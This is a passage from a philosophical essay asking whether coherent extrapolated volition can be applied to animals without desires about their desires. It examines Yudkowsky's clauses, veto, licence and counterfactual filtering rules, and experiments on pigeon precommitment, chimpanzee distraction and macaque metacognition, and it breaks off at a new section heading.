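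He argues that there could also be beings whose choices we should respect even though nothing is good or bad for them. His example is Artemis, an imaginary agent who reflects competently on what to do but cannot feel emotions, pleasure or pain. His conditions for autonomy are meant to be sufficient, not necessary, so a dog's failure to meet them does not prove that it lacks autonomy. But if he is right about Artemis, the capacity to direct one's life and the capacity to have a good one can exist separately. A lack of higher-order attitudes might then deprive a dog of the first without affecting the second.

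### Weighing reflective and unreflective preferences

Anyone who combines the wishes of people and animals has to decide how to weigh preferences that have survived reflection against preferences that nobody has reflected on. One rule is that the reflective preference wins whenever the two disagree. One person's considered preference for slightly cheaper meat would then outweigh the pain of any number of animals. Animals' preferences would matter only when no reflective being had a preference between the options, which would happen so rarely that the rule would exclude animals almost entirely.

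Alternatively, we can weigh the two kinds of preference against each other, so that a strong unreflective preference can outweigh a weak reflective one. Reflection can still take priority within a single life. We can go by the unwilling addict's considered view of his craving and still deny that his considered view of something else outranks a dog's hunger.

To justify the first rule, someone would have to show that reflection gives a preference a different kind of importance. If Watson is right, a preference doesn't gain that importance just by being higher-order. Respect for rational agents doesn't justify the rule either, because it protects people's authority over their own lives but gives them no general right to have their preferences satisfied at another being's expense.

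One could justify weighing first-order and higher-order desires against each other by treating both as measurements of how much something matters to the being that wants it. When a person says after careful thought that a painful operation would be worth it, we learn more about what matters to him than we do from seeing him flinch, so reflection is the more accurate measurement. But something doesn't matter less to a being because we have only the less accurate measurement of it. Besides, a person who is deciding whether an operation is worth the pain has to start from how bad the pain feels. It would be odd to rely on such feelings in people and ignore them in dogs.

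This justification works only if we discover through reflection how much things matter to us. If Frankfurt was right that people constitute themselves by deciding which desires to make their own, reflection partly creates what it seems to measure, and the analogy with scales fails. Someone could then give a more direct defense of trading off, on the grounds that a being's attraction to food or aversion to pain matters whether or not the being reflects on it.

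On either justification, we would need a way to compare the strength of human and animal preferences. We might estimate how much weight people give on reflection to being free of pain, apart from pain's effects on their work and movement, and compare this with how hard an animal tries to avoid pain. But we can't work out from these two figures how to convert one into the other, and any ratio we choose may be fairly arbitrary. The animal's behaviour could also mislead us, as the example of the man with the radios shows. These problems are reasons to be unsure how much a dog's preferences count, but not to give them almost no weight.

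A dog's desires can have some authority even though it has not endorsed them. Endorsement seems to get its authority from something else, such as a judgment about what is worth doing, and a desire can matter to a being that has not endorsed it. Endorsement still affects who gets to decide. If a man has thought about the risks of an operation and refuses it, his refusal can settle the matter, even if the operation would do him good. A dog that struggles on the vet's table gives us a reason to stop, and the more frightened it is, the stronger the reason. But it has made no judgment for us to defer to, so we can go ahead with the treatment for its sake when we could not do the same to the man.

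## Which steps of coherent extrapolated volition need higher-order desires

A dog's desires may have some authority without its endorsement, but a procedure for extrapolating them could require something the dog lacks. Yudkowsky explains each part of his formula for CEV, so we can check this one clause at a time. Under the formula, our CEV is what we would wish for if we knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people we want to be, and had matured further together. The extrapolation should also proceed as we wish.

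### Knowing more and thinking faster

To apply the clause "knew more" to Fred, we need to know that he wants the diamond, what he believes about the boxes and how he chooses between them, but not what he thinks about wanting the diamond.

Yudkowsky illustrates thinking faster with someone who plans to get a banana using an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week's thought, this person would see and prefer a simpler method that uses three ropes and a teddy bear. This extrapolation needs a goal, some way of searching for plans, and a preference for plans that take less trouble. A dog that runs along a fence looking for a gap seems to have all of these to some degree.

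He extends "thought faster" to cover thinking smarter, which includes giving existing mental processes more computing power or more neurons. A dog that already works out routes would then work out longer ones. But if the dog has no process for evaluating its own desires, there is none to speed up, and adding one would be a different and much larger change.

*Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) challenges the idea that some idealizations need no higher-order attitudes. Theories typically define idealized preferences as what a person would want with full information, rational reflection, enough time and no pressure. The paper argues that these requirements are meta-preferences, or preferences about preferences, so nobody can define a person's idealized preferences without taking meta-preferences into account. If so, even the step from box A to box B relies on Fred's preference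 for having well-informed preferences.

Fred probably does have that preference, but we can explain the step without it. He wants the diamond, and a true belief about where it is will help him get it. *Position* (2026), a paper about what AI systems should aim at, makes this point more generally, arguing that accuracy and competence are needed to achieve almost any set of goals, and that the phrase "if we knew more, thought faster" presupposes both. We can also check a belief against the world without asking what anybody wants.

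This reply works less well for the other requirements. We can't infer from Fred's desire for the diamond how long he should reflect or which kinds of pressure would distort his choice. If Fred's meta-preferences don't settle these questions, the extrapolator has to rely on its own.

The essay *coherent extrapolated dreaming* tests extrapolation on a machine that has no attitudes towards its goals. A robot vacuum cleaner maps a house, locates itself on the map, and plans how to clean the floor. If we gave it a floor plan of the Earth's entire surface and a planning algorithm efficient enough to use it, it might set out to vacuum the Earth. However long it thought or explored, it would never learn anything new about its own values. The essay suggests that we don't really need to extrapolate such a machine, because we can read its goal from its program.

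This is a little too strong. If the robot's map is wrong, we can't tell from its goal alone which room it should enter. We would work that out the same way we worked out that Fred wants box B. But this would not make the robot any wiser. The essay contrasts the robot with a person who has spent his life conforming to local conventions. We would hope that wisdom would lead him to see the limits of those conventions, whereas better knowledge and planning might only help him conform more closely. So a being can know more and think faster without higher-order desires, but this may not improve its goals. The essay leaves open what allows humans to reshape theirs.

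### Fred and Steve

To apply "were more the people we wished we were", we need to know what Fred wishes he were like. Some such wishes, like wanting to be taller or to play the flute, are about oneself but not about one's desires, so they aren't second-order. Yudkowsky's main example does involve a second-order desire.

Suppose Fred has decided to murder Steve. He says Steve hurts people and needs to be stopped. If we could look inside Fred's mind, we would find that this reason is a rationalization and that he wants to kill Steve because he hates him. But we would also find that Fred believes hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill, and that he hopes to grow into a celestial being of pure energy who won't hate anyone.

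In Yudkowsky's example, celestial beings turn out to be a myth, but we predict that Fred's desire to be free of hatred would survive this discovery and grow stronger over the years. We also predict that if his hatred diminished, he would reject his desire to kill Steve and be horrified by his earlier self. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include the murder.

The prediction that Fred would repudiate the desire isn't enough to support this conclusion. If we reduced Fred's love for his sister, he might stop wanting to visit her and come to regard his earlier visits as a waste of time, but we would not conclude that his volition excludes seeing her. Fred wants to be rid of his hatred but not his love, so we can use his second-order desire to decide which emotion to reduce. Watson might say that Fred's belief about hatred matters, rather than his hope. Either would exclude the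 murder from his volition, and a dog presumably has neither.

Suppose a dog hates the dog next door and loves its owner. A model of this dog with less hatred would stop trying to bite its neighbour, and a model with less love would stop waiting at the door. Nothing in the dog gives us a reason to prefer one model over the other. We might sensibly choose the friendlier one, but that would be our preference. The clause "were more the people we wished we were" therefore needs attitudes that the dog lacks. Without them, the clause leaves the dog as it is, but we may still be able to extrapolate a good deal by correcting the dog's beliefs.

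### Growing up together

The clause "had grown up farther together" concerns the influence of other people. Yudkowsky does not want to extrapolate the person you would become if you made all your decisions alone in a padded cell. People predictably interact, and some social forces make them nicer. Living with others can change first-order desires directly. A child in a family that loves olives may start to love them too, without forming any opinion about wanting olives. A dog may start to enjoy a game because the other dogs in the house play it.

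Yudkowsky does not think that every influence belongs in the extrapolation. Our CEV might decline, for example, to search for the most appealing trash-talk TV show. Leaving an influence out requires a standard for telling growing up from merely changing. A person's views about how they want others to influence them could provide that standard. A dog presumably has no such views, so whoever runs the extrapolation would have to decide whether it grows up further with a patient owner or in a pack that chases sheep.

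### What changes in the Arbital version

Arbital's three directions of extrapolation are knowledge, arguments and reflectivity. They do not mention the people we wished we were or growing up together.

Arbital's version looks less demanding, because reflectivity consists of self-knowledge and self-control, which a being could have without wishing to be different. But more self-control doesn't settle what Fred will do about Steve. He will spare Steve if the part of him that objects to hatred gains control, but if his hatred gains control, he will murder Steve more calmly and efficiently. Arbital leaves open which part should be in control, whereas in the 2004 version, Fred's wish to be without hatred helps to settle that.

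Considering arguments also requires more of a being than finding an easier way to reach a banana. Arbital notes that rotating spiral patterns that effectively hack the brain might change a person's mind. To exclude them, it appeals to "meta-level conditions that we would endorse" for distinguishing valid arguments from those that merely change our minds. When an argument would change what someone wants, these conditions are partly a standard for how to acquire desires, so higher-order attitudes matter here too.

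A dog can't follow arguments, but drugs, training and bad frights can change what it wants. It has no conditions of its own for accepting or rejecting these changes. Wilcox's view that manipulation takes away some of an animal's control over its desires might give a reason to exclude the changes caused by drugs, and it does not require the dog to endorse anything.

### Three ways to filter desires

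The clause "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" determines which of a being's desires go into the extrapolation. We can read it as any of three rules. Let D be the being's first-order desires.

- A veto rule removes from D whatever the being wants left out.
- A licence rule keeps only what the being wants included.
- A counterfactual rule keeps what the being would want included after the other improvements, such as knowing more and thinking faster.

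The veto rule removes from D the set E of desires that the being wants excluded, which gives D \ E. The licence rule keeps only the desires in D that also belong to the set I of desires that the being wants included, which gives D ∩ I. If the being has no higher-order attitudes, E and I are both empty, so the veto rule returns all of D and the licence rule returns the empty set.

Suppose Fred has just three first-order desires: to kill Steve, to protect his neighbours, and to eat a banana. He is glad that he wants to protect his neighbours. He thinks he wants to kill Steve for their sake, so he is happy for that desire to count as well. He has never considered whether his desire for the banana should count.

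The veto rule keeps all three desires, including the desire to kill Steve, because Fred wants nothing left out. The licence rule keeps the desires to kill Steve and to protect the neighbours, but drops the desire for a banana. The counterfactual rule depends on what Fred would want included if he understood himself better and had more time to think. He would want the desire to kill Steve left out, because it comes from hatred, and he would presumably not object to the desire for a banana.

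| Rule | What remains for Fred | What remains for a dog |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | Killing Steve, protecting his neighbours, the banana | All its first-order desires |
| Licence | Killing Steve, protecting his neighbours | Nothing |
| Counterfactual | Protecting his neighbours, the banana | Depends on how the rule treats desires about which the dog would have no view |

If we go by what Fred now thinks of each desire, only the counterfactual rule gives Yudkowsky's verdict about Steve. A veto rule could give the same verdict if we applied Fred's general attitudes for him. He already objects to killing out of hatred, so we could treat him as vetoing any desire to kill that comes from hatred, even if he doesn't recognise that it does. We would need to know where the desire came from, but Fred would not have to change his mind about anything.

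A veto can also rest on a mistake. *wanting to want*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a man called Larry whose upbringing has taught him that homosexuality is wrong. He is attracted to his friend Ted and desperately wants not to be. A veto rule removes the attraction from his volition. A commenter suggests that Larry really has a second-order desire to do the right thing and a false belief about what that is. His wish to be rid of the attraction would then be instrumental, like Fred's desire for box A, and would disappear if he corrected the belief, so the counterfactual rule would restore the attraction.

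The counterfactual rule may not settle anything for a dog. If the dog would still have no view about its desires after learning more and thinking faster, we again have to choose between a veto, which would keep those desires, and a licence, which would discard them.

Yudkowsky's wording supports more than one of these rules. He explains the clause by saying that a volition covers "only those desires" that its owner "would want" it to cover. "Only" suggests a licence, and "would want" may suggest a counterfactual, although people also use "would want" for what someone would say if asked. He then phrases the procedure's question in the present tense, "Does Fred want this desire included in his volition?", and the literal answer is no if Fred has never thought about the desire. Elsewhere he says that people's wishes might conflict less after extrapolation partly because some conflicts come from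 "decisions we would not want our extrapolated volitions to include", which sounds like a veto.

A strict licence rule is hard to accept even when applied to people. Hardly anyone has formed a wish about whether their fear of falling or their liking for warm rooms should count, so the rule would discard such desires. We could keep them by considering what people would say if asked, but this wouldn't work for a dog, which couldn't understand the question.

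The licence rule also faces the regress that Watson found in Frankfurt's theory. If every desire needs a licence, so does the second-order desire that provides it. If the rule applies only to first-order desires, the regress stops, but then second-order desires count without a licence, and it is unclear why first-order desires can't. A veto rule avoids this problem because a desire counts until something removes it. It also fits Yudkowsky's purpose better. He wants to avoid acting in our name in ways that we will predictably regret or that come from desires we don't want to have. A desire that its owner would never disown doesn't carry that risk.

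*An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences* (2021) also keeps existing preferences by default. It adapts AGM, a standard theory of belief revision, to preferences, and preserves as much of the original ranking as it can. Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas and bananas to cherries, and then commits to preferring cherries to apples. These three preferences form a circle, so the person has to give up one of the original two. In the model, the agent's preferences over the comparisons determine which one. An agent without these higher-order preferences would still have a ranking, but might have no basis for choosing which comparison to give up. By analogy, a dog without higher-order attitudes could have some unresolved conflicts and still have a volition to extrapolate.

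### What a wiser self would choose

People often think of extrapolation as asking what a wiser version of someone would want. Yudkowsky points out that a procedure can identify which version is wiser only by using somebody's judgment of wisdom. It cannot start with the wiser self's judgment, because it has not yet identified that self. He gives the example of an invented word, "flongy", whose meaning nobody can settle by consulting a flongier version of themselves, because they would need to know the meaning before they could find that version.

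It makes sense to ask how you would define wisdom after learning more and thinking faster, because neither improvement depends on your idea of wisdom. You can then ask how a version of you who is wiser by that definition would define it. Repeating this may eventually give the same answer each time. Yudkowsky compares the process to climbing a mountain from the foothills of your current self, and says your volition can't reach down "like a skyhook" and lift you to the top.

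Suppose a dog knows more and thinks faster but still has no view about what would make it wiser. The next round can't begin, because the dog has no definition of "wiser" to use. It keeps what it gained from the earlier steps, such as knowing where the biscuits are and how to get round the fence, but its extrapolation ends sooner than a person's. If we gave it a definition of wisdom, such as being patient with small children, we would be using a skyhook.

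An adult who has never thought about wisdom may be in a different position, because he might form a view of it once he knew more. So for the process to reach a view of wisdom, a being needs to be disposed to form one after improvements that don't depend on that view, but it need not have one already.

The same order can apply to filtering desires. The procedure has to determine whether Fred wants a desire included before it determines what his volition favours, but it could let him learn more before either step, as the counterfactual rule requires. Yudkowsky is also flexible about the order. If a procedure found no coherent wishes, he would allow it to try one alternative order before stopping.

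### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky uses three quantities, which he calls ad hoc, to describe how an extrapolation can become less reliable. Two of these are spread, which is unpredictability, and muddle, which is inconsistency. Fred would be muddled about the boxes if he refused to consider that the diamond might be in box B or to discuss what should happen if he was wrong, but would still be indignant to find box A empty.

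Distance depends on how firm the steps were and how hard the result would be to explain to the person. At a short distance, he would readily agree once he heard the explanation. At a medium distance, he would need long education and argument before the result seemed obvious. At a long distance, he would find it incomprehensible. Yudkowsky places the exclusion of Steve's murder at a medium distance, but suspects we would call it short if people routinely modified their own minds.

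In his view, distance, like spread, should weaken demands to act more than it weakens warnings. If our remote future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, that may not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably is a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

For a dog, it makes more sense to measure an extrapolation's distance by the firmness of its steps than by how well the dog would understand an explanation. A dog can't understand any explanation, so the second measure would make even sending it to the right cupboard a long-distance extrapolation. That can't be right, since we have corrected only one belief and can easily predict what the dog will do.

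None of the three quantities requires higher-order desires, and a muddle can be sorted out without reflection. Arbital gives the example of someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. We could offer all three toppings at once and see which one the person picks, find out which they would enjoy most, or let them choose and just make sure the pizza isn't poisonous. It might also help to work out what they would ask for after learning that their preferences were circular. Only this last approach requires them to think about their own preferences, and Arbital suggests returning to one of the others if the answer varies wildly with how we explain the problem. The first approach would also work for a dog with circular food preferences, since we could put down three bowls and see which one it picks.

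Yudkowsky writes that CEV doesn't force people's wishes to agree, and that it might find nothing that humanity can be said to want. Extrapolated volitions need not all be coherent, so he says the AI should act only on the coherent parts and keep acceptable options open where the extrapolation could go in several directions.

Yudkowsky allows for wishes that turn out to conflict or to be unpredictable when we extrapolate them. That does not justify accepting the licence rule and concluding that the dog wants nothing, because the rule discards the dog's wishes before we find out whether they are coherent.

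Arbital also warns against accepting every extrapolation that finds no coherent wish. If an extrapolation finds no agreement about pizza toppings, the AI should leave pizza toppings alone. But if it finds no coherent sense in which people would want to avoid being killed by an AI that turns everything into paperclips, the designers may have chosen "a silly way to construe somebody's volition". A rule implying that a hungry dog has no wish to eat looks like the same kind of mistake.

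## How to tell whether an animal has desires about its desires

Several parts of Yudkowsky's procedure need higher-order attitudes, but this makes a dog's volition hard to extrapolate only if dogs have no such attitudes. Frankfurt and Watson both assumed that dogs have none, without citing evidence. Even Wilcox, who thinks animals can own their desires to some degree, accepts that they cannot reflect on or endorse those desires, "exempting some possible borderline cases".

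Animals can't tell us whether they have desires about their desires, so the evidence has to come from what they do. Psychologists have found that some pigeons choose in advance to make a later temptation unavailable, that chimpanzees play with toys while they wait for a larger reward, and that monkeys decline memory tests they would probably fail. If a person did any of these things, we might take it as a sign that they had thought about their own mind.

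### What would count as evidence

A dog that leaves a sausage on the table because it expects a scolding needs only first-order desires to control itself. It wants the sausage, but it wants to stay out of trouble more. Frankfurt's wantons can control themselves in this way. The 2019 review *Self‐control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates* mentions a female chimpanzee who knew where food was hidden and learned not to go to it when a dominant male could take it from her. Nothing in the story suggests she objected to wanting the food.

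Planning doesn't require higher-order desires either, since the wanton addict may plan carefully how to get his drug. Metacognition comes closer because it means monitoring and controlling one's own mental processes. But experiments on it mostly test what an animal knows or remembers, and a monkey could notice that it has forgotten something without having any desires about its desires.

Better evidence would be behaviour aimed at a desire itself. Suppose a man wants to stop eating cake at night. He could lock the cake in a cupboard or take a pill that removes his appetite for it. Either would keep him from eating the cake, but the pill works by changing what he wants. If he takes it for that reason, he has a second-order desire.

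An animal might learn to take an appetite-changing pill only because good things tended to follow. To rule this out, we would want to see it take the pill when its appetite was about to make it lose something and leave the pill alone at other times. We would also want it to try new ways of changing the same appetite without training.

Even an animal that did all this might have only an instrumental second-order desire, like Frankfurt's physician. If it had a basic one, it would try to get rid of an appetite that did it no harm. We would also have to check that the appetite was not unpleasant, because an animal can want a hunger pang to end, just as it wants an itch to end, without having any desire about its desire for food.

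### Pigeons that remove a temptation

Rachlin and Green (1972), in *Commitment, Choice and Self-Control*, gave pigeons two linked choices. In the later one, Choice Y, a pigeon could have access to grain for 2 seconds immediately or for 4 seconds after a 4-second delay. The pigeons always took the smaller, immediate reward.

In the earlier choice, Choice X, both options began with a wait of T seconds. After the wait, one option led to Choice Y and the other led only to the large, delayed reward. When T was small, the pigeons chose the option leading to Choice Y and then took the small reward. When T was large, they chose the option that led only to the large reward.

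The psychiatrist George Ainslie reported a related experiment in 1974. His pigeons got a small amount of food immediately if they pecked a key, and a larger amount later if they didn't. Most of them pecked it on more than 95 per cent of trials. He then gave them a key of another colour, which they could peck earlier to prevent the tempting key from becoming available. Three of the ten pigeons pecked the earlier key consistently. They did not peck it when it had no effect on the later temptation, so they were not just pecking whatever lit up.

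Giving up a future option in this way is called precommitment, and it looks a lot like a second-order volition. The pigeon resembles an addict who hands his money to a friend before a party. It acts while it still prefers the larger reward, and against a desire it is about to have. We would naturally say the addict wants his desire to stay sober to win. Ainslie, in *Annotated Bibliography*, describes his birds in similar terms, as "motivated to forestall their own future behavior".

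#### The explanation from discounting

There is a simpler explanation, which is that animals value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it. Psychologists call this delay discounting, and they often describe it with a hyperbolic formula:

V = A / (1 + kD)

V is the present value of a reward, A is its amount, D is the delay, and k is how steeply the animal discounts. Suppose k is 1 per second. At Choice Y, the small reward is worth 2 / (1 + 0) = 2, and the large one is worth 4 / (1 + 4) = 0.8, so the pigeon takes the small one. Ten seconds earlier, the small reward is worth 2 / 11, or about 0.18, and the large one is worth 4 / 15, or about 0.27, so the pigeon prefers the large one. With these numbers, its preference switches when T is 3 seconds.

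The switch depends on the shape of the discount curve. Under exponential discounting, each second of delay reduces a reward's value by the same percentage, so an extra wait before both rewards would reduce their values in the same proportion and the pigeon would never change its mind. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2012) explain in *Don't Let Me Do That!* that the measured curves of humans and animals are steeper than exponential at short delays and shallower at long ones, a shape that can produce a reversal.

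The formula includes amounts of grain and delays, but no desires. It also leaves out what the pigeon has learned from earlier trials. The option leading to Choice Y gives access to the large reward too, so it should look at least as good as the other option unless the pigeon somehow expects to end up with the small reward. The pigeon can learn to expect this because, over many trials, that option has led to a small amount of grain. It doesn't have to know that its own impatience is the reason, and it would have learned the same thing if a machine had made the later choice for it.

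Kurth-Nelson and Redish tested whether four computer models of learning, which estimate the future reward to expect from each situation, could precommit. Three could not, because they produced hyperbolic discounting only in special cases. The fourth combines many simple learners that each discount exponentially at a different rate, and the average of their discounting is close to hyperbolic. This model can precommit without having a desire about a desire, so precommitment alone does not show that a pigeon has one.

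Other experiments support the simpler explanation. *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement* (Ainslie and Herrnstein, 1981) tested six pigeons that had no way to commit themselves. The birds chose between a short period of access to grain and a longer one that came 4 seconds later. As the delay before the shorter period increased from 0 to 12 seconds, all six switched to the longer one.

*Early commitment facilitates optimal choice by pigeons* (Zentall, Case and Berry, 2016) reports that a delay between choosing and getting food can improve a pigeon's choices in a different task. Choosing one coloured key gave food and then a chance to get more from a second key, but choosing the second key first gave food only once. Four pigeons had to choose 20 seconds before any food arrived, and by the end of training they picked the better key 86 per cent of the time. Another four, which got food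 straight after choosing, picked it 40 per cent of the time. The experimenters imposed the delay, so the first group did better without having resolved to do anything.

#### Could a pigeon foresee its own impulse?

Discounting shows that a pigeon could precommit without a second-order volition, but it doesn't show that pigeons actually precommit this way. Kurth-Nelson and Redish suggest that precommitment might arise entirely within a system of learned habits, with no anticipation of the change in preference. Alternatively, one system in the brain might search through possible futures, predict that a more impulsive system will take the small reward, and stop it from doing so. Some researchers assume that precommitment requires this kind of insight, but Kurth-Nelson and Redish say nobody knows to what extent it does.

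In *Commitment using punishment* (1996), the pigeons' behaviour looks even more like an addict's. They could commit themselves to the larger reward by choosing a situation in which taking the smaller one led to punishment. They still occasionally took the smaller reward and suffered the punishment. The pull of immediate food could explain these lapses as well as it explains the original preference for the smaller reward, so the lapses don't show that the birds had made a resolution and broken it.

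If some pigeons do foresee their impulses and act to avoid giving in to them, they have second-order volitions and are not wantons. I doubt this would matter much for extrapolation, because such a pigeon would want not to act on its impatience only because it wanted more grain. Someone extrapolating its volition could get the same result from its desire for grain.

The discounting explanation also applies to people. Someone who puts ice cream out of sight may just value it less when it is further away. We credit some people with a second-order desire because they tell us they object to the craving and they try many different ways to weaken it. The pigeons could not try different ways because they had only the key the experimenters gave them.

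### Chimpanzees that distract themselves

In 2007, the psychologists Theodore Evans and Michael Beran tested whether chimpanzees can make waiting easier for themselves. A chimpanzee received one candy every 30 seconds as long as it left the growing pile alone. According to Scientific American's *Monkey See, Monkey Ignore*, the chimpanzees built up about 17 candies when they had toys and about 11 when they didn't. Some waited as long as 18 minutes (BioEd Online, *Chimps practise self control*).

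These numbers show that toys help chimpanzees resist candy, but not that the chimpanzees used them for that purpose. A toy might distract a chimpanzee from candy just as a loud noise would. So Evans and Beran added a condition in which the chimpanzees could see the candies but not reach them. The chimpanzees played with the toys more when the candies were within reach, and they would have no obvious reason to do so if they were playing only for fun. *Chimpanzee Cognitive Control* interprets the behaviour as strategic.

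A critic could still explain this behavior by learned association. A chimpanzee that happens to play when candies are within reach ends up with more of them, so it may learn to play in that situation without knowing why this works. Food within reach might also make it restless, so that it handles whatever is nearby. The anthropologist Brian Hare suggested to BioEd Online that low-ranking chimpanzees, which often have to wait their turn for the best fruit, may distract themselves to pass the time. The chimpanzees could have brought such a habit to the experiment.

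If a chimpanzee understood how distraction helps it wait, we might expect it to use other distractions too. *How Is Chimpanzee Self-Control Influenced by Social Setting?* tested this to some extent by letting pairs of chimpanzees wait for candies with or without physical access to each other. Access made no difference to how long they waited, and they interacted very little. Protecting their candies might partly explain why they stayed put, but not entirely, because they sometimes walked away from them. This is some evidence against the idea that chimpanzees look for distraction as such, although another chimpanzee may be less absorbing than a toy.

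This kind of experiment comes closest of the three to the man with the appetite pill, because distraction may work by making the candy less tempting. But an action can weaken a desire without being aimed at doing so. A dog that falls asleep stops wanting its dinner for a while, but it didn't fall asleep in order to stop wanting it. If the chimpanzees were using distraction as a strategy, their aim may have been to get candy rather than to weaken their desire for it.

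Dogs do something similar. *Reward type and behavioural patterns predict dogs’ success* describes an experiment in which dogs could get food they preferred by waiting. Dogs that stayed further from the bowls, lay down or looked away from the food waited more often. Children who cover their eyes or rest their heads on their arms also wait better than children who look at the treat. However, the dogs had no toys, and the experiment doesn't show that looking away caused them to wait. A dog that was less excited by the food might have been more likely both to look away and to wait.

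Self-control doesn't show that an animal has desires about its desires, because an animal can wait for more food just because it wants more food. *Thinking chickens*, a review of research on the domestic chicken, suggests that self-control may be related to self-awareness and autonomy. It lists rats, lemurs, rhesus monkeys, chimpanzees, orangutans and pigeons among the animals that can give up a small reward for a larger one later. If this ability were enough for higher-order desires, there would be very few wantons.

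### Monkeys that decline a memory test

*Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* summarises the design of an experiment, published in 2001, in which the psychologist Robert Hampton showed rhesus macaques a picture and later tested whether they could pick it out from others. On some trials, a monkey could decline the test and receive a less preferred food. After longer delays, the monkeys did worse on the test and declined it more often. When they could decline, they still did well on the long-delay tests they chose to take.

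The monkeys seem to have declined tests when they had forgotten the picture. If they had declined at random, they would have done no better on the tests they accepted than on the tests they had to take.

In another experiment, Kornell, Son and Terrace had monkeys place a bet after each answer. One icon gave a large reward for a correct answer and nothing for a mistake, and the other gave a small reward either way. The monkeys chose the risky icon more often after correct answers than after errors. In *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, Templer, Brown and Hampton (2018) used a harder test. Monkeys saw five images and had to report which of two had come first. They made more mistakes when the two images had appeared close together in the sequence, and were more likely to avoid those tests.

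#### Simpler explanations and replies

One objection is that the monkeys learned to associate some cue with failure. In Hampton's design, a monkey could have learned, without checking its memory, that it does badly after long delays and does better by declining the test. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) describes how researchers responded by testing whether animals would carry the behaviour over to new tasks and images. Some researchers also withheld all rewards and penalties until the end of a set of trials, so that the animals could not easily learn which individual responses had been rewarded. Researchers now agree that simple associative learning cannot explain all the results.

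Another objection is that an animal that doesn't remember the picture might decline the test by default, because declining competes with only a weak tendency to choose any answer. Experimenters can prevent this by offering the option to decline before the test appears, as Hampton did, or by asking for a bet after the animal has answered. Apes and macaques express confidence or doubt accurately in both cases.

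The philosopher Peter Carruthers and the psychologist David Williams give an explanation that is harder to rule out. They suggest that animals respond to risk, or to feelings such as anxiety and curiosity, without being aware of their own uncertainty. A monkey that has forgotten the picture may take the safe option because it feels anxious. Josef Perner draws a related distinction between being in a state and knowing that one is in it.

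Subias and colleagues report that when part of the prefrontal cortex was impaired, monkeys could remember or perceive something but behave as if they didn't know it. This suggests that judging a memory is a separate process from having one. Monkeys are also prone to misjudging how well they have done because of indirect cues, such as how similar the images are. These findings support the claim that monkeys have procedural metacognition, which means feelings of knowing or uncertainty that guide behaviour without requiring any concept of knowledge. Neither finding shows the stronger claim that a monkey thinks of its memory as a memory.

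#### The balance of opinion

In a December 2024 review, Subias and colleagues describe a consensus that great apes and some macaques can monitor and control some of their cognitive processes. They consider the evidence on capuchin monkeys unclear. Some researchers still hold that metacognition is uniquely human, and researchers disagree about whether the procedural kind counts as metacognition. Hampton (2019) concludes that monkeys are "sometimes metacognitive" and that some of their metacognition appears to be based on introspection.

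Someone could accept all of this and still think that monkeys are wantons. Perner's distinction applies to desires as well as memories, because wanting food is different from knowing that one wants it. To have a second-order desire, a monkey would need to represent its desire for food and also want either to have that desire or not to have it. Hampton's monkeys declined tests to get food, and nothing they did depended on any attitude toward their desire for it.

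The same is true of the ape experiments that look most like reflection. O'Madagain and colleagues let chimpanzees choose between two boxes of food, then showed them a second view through lenses that changed how large the food looked. When this view conflicted with their choice, the chimpanzees looked into the boxes from above before choosing again, as five-year-old children did but three-year-olds did not. The chimpanzees reconsidered which reward was larger but, as far as anyone can tell, not whether to want the larger one.

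### Which animals the argument covers

No experiment of these three kinds gives good evidence that an animal has a desire about its desires. This lack of evidence is only weak support for the conclusion that all animals are wantons, since the experimenters were looking for other things.

The argument from wantons applies most clearly to an animal that cannot represent its own mental states at all, because it could hardly want to lose a desire it cannot represent. Most species may be like this, but nobody has established that any of the animals in these experiments are. It is reasonable to assume that pigeons and dogs have no higher-order desires, since first-order desires explain what they do and there is no positive evidence of anything more. Great apes are the most doubtful case, because they seem to monitor what they know, they check a choice when there is reason to doubt it, and they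 may distract themselves on purpose. Macaques are doubtful too, although the evidence comes mainly from how they judge their memories.

Choice tests, which measure what an animal wants and how strongly, would not settle these cases, because an animal can rank foods without any view of its appetites. A better experiment would give chimpanzees control over an appetite. They could first learn, with nothing at stake, that a certain drink temporarily removes their interest in candy. Later, the experimenters would offer the drink just before a task in which a chimpanzee that grabs a candy loses a larger reward. If chimpanzees took the drink the first time they faced this task, and ignored it when grabbing candy would not lose them the larger reward, they could not have learned this from rewards in the task.

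The experiment assumes that a chimpanzee can tell when its appetite has changed. This is plausible because rats and pigs can learn to press levers differently depending on whether they are anxious, and those trained with drug-induced anxiety can respond the same way to anxiety with other causes. But even a chimpanzee that passed might want to lose its appetite for candy only to get the larger reward. If the argument covers only beings with no higher-order attitudes, it would not apply to that chimpanzee. We still would not know what sort of chimpanzee it wished to be, which is what Yudkowsky's clause about "the people we wished we were" requires.

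To find a basic second-order desire, experimenters would need an animal that tries to lose an appetite even though the appetite does it no harm and doesn't feel bad. It is hard to design a convincing test of this for any being that can't talk, including a human infant. If chimpanzees repeatedly failed to control an appetite for candy but easily learned to put the candy out of reach, that would be fairly good evidence that they have no desires about their desires. Dogs could take a simpler version of this test. Until someone runs it, anyone judging what a dog would want should start from its first-order desires, without assuming that it has any others.

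## Idealizing first-order preferences by adding information alone

First-order desires are enough for a simple form of extrapolation called information-only idealization. We hold fixed the things a being wants for their own sake, replace its false beliefs with true ones, and work out what it would then choose. This is the main reply to the argument that a wanton has nothing to extrapolate. We have already used it on Fred and on the dog at the wrong cupboard, but only one desire was relevant in each case. When a being wants several things, we also need a way to combine its desires.

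Decision theorists multiply how much the being values each possible outcome by how likely that outcome is, and add up the results:

U(a) = Σ p(o | a) × v(o)

U(a) is the value of an action a, v(o) is how much the being values an outcome o, and p(o | a) is the probability of o if the being does a. We predict what the being will do by using probabilities that match its own expectations. We idealize its preferences by substituting the true probabilities, or the best available estimates, and recalculating U with v unchanged.

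### The dog and the antifreeze

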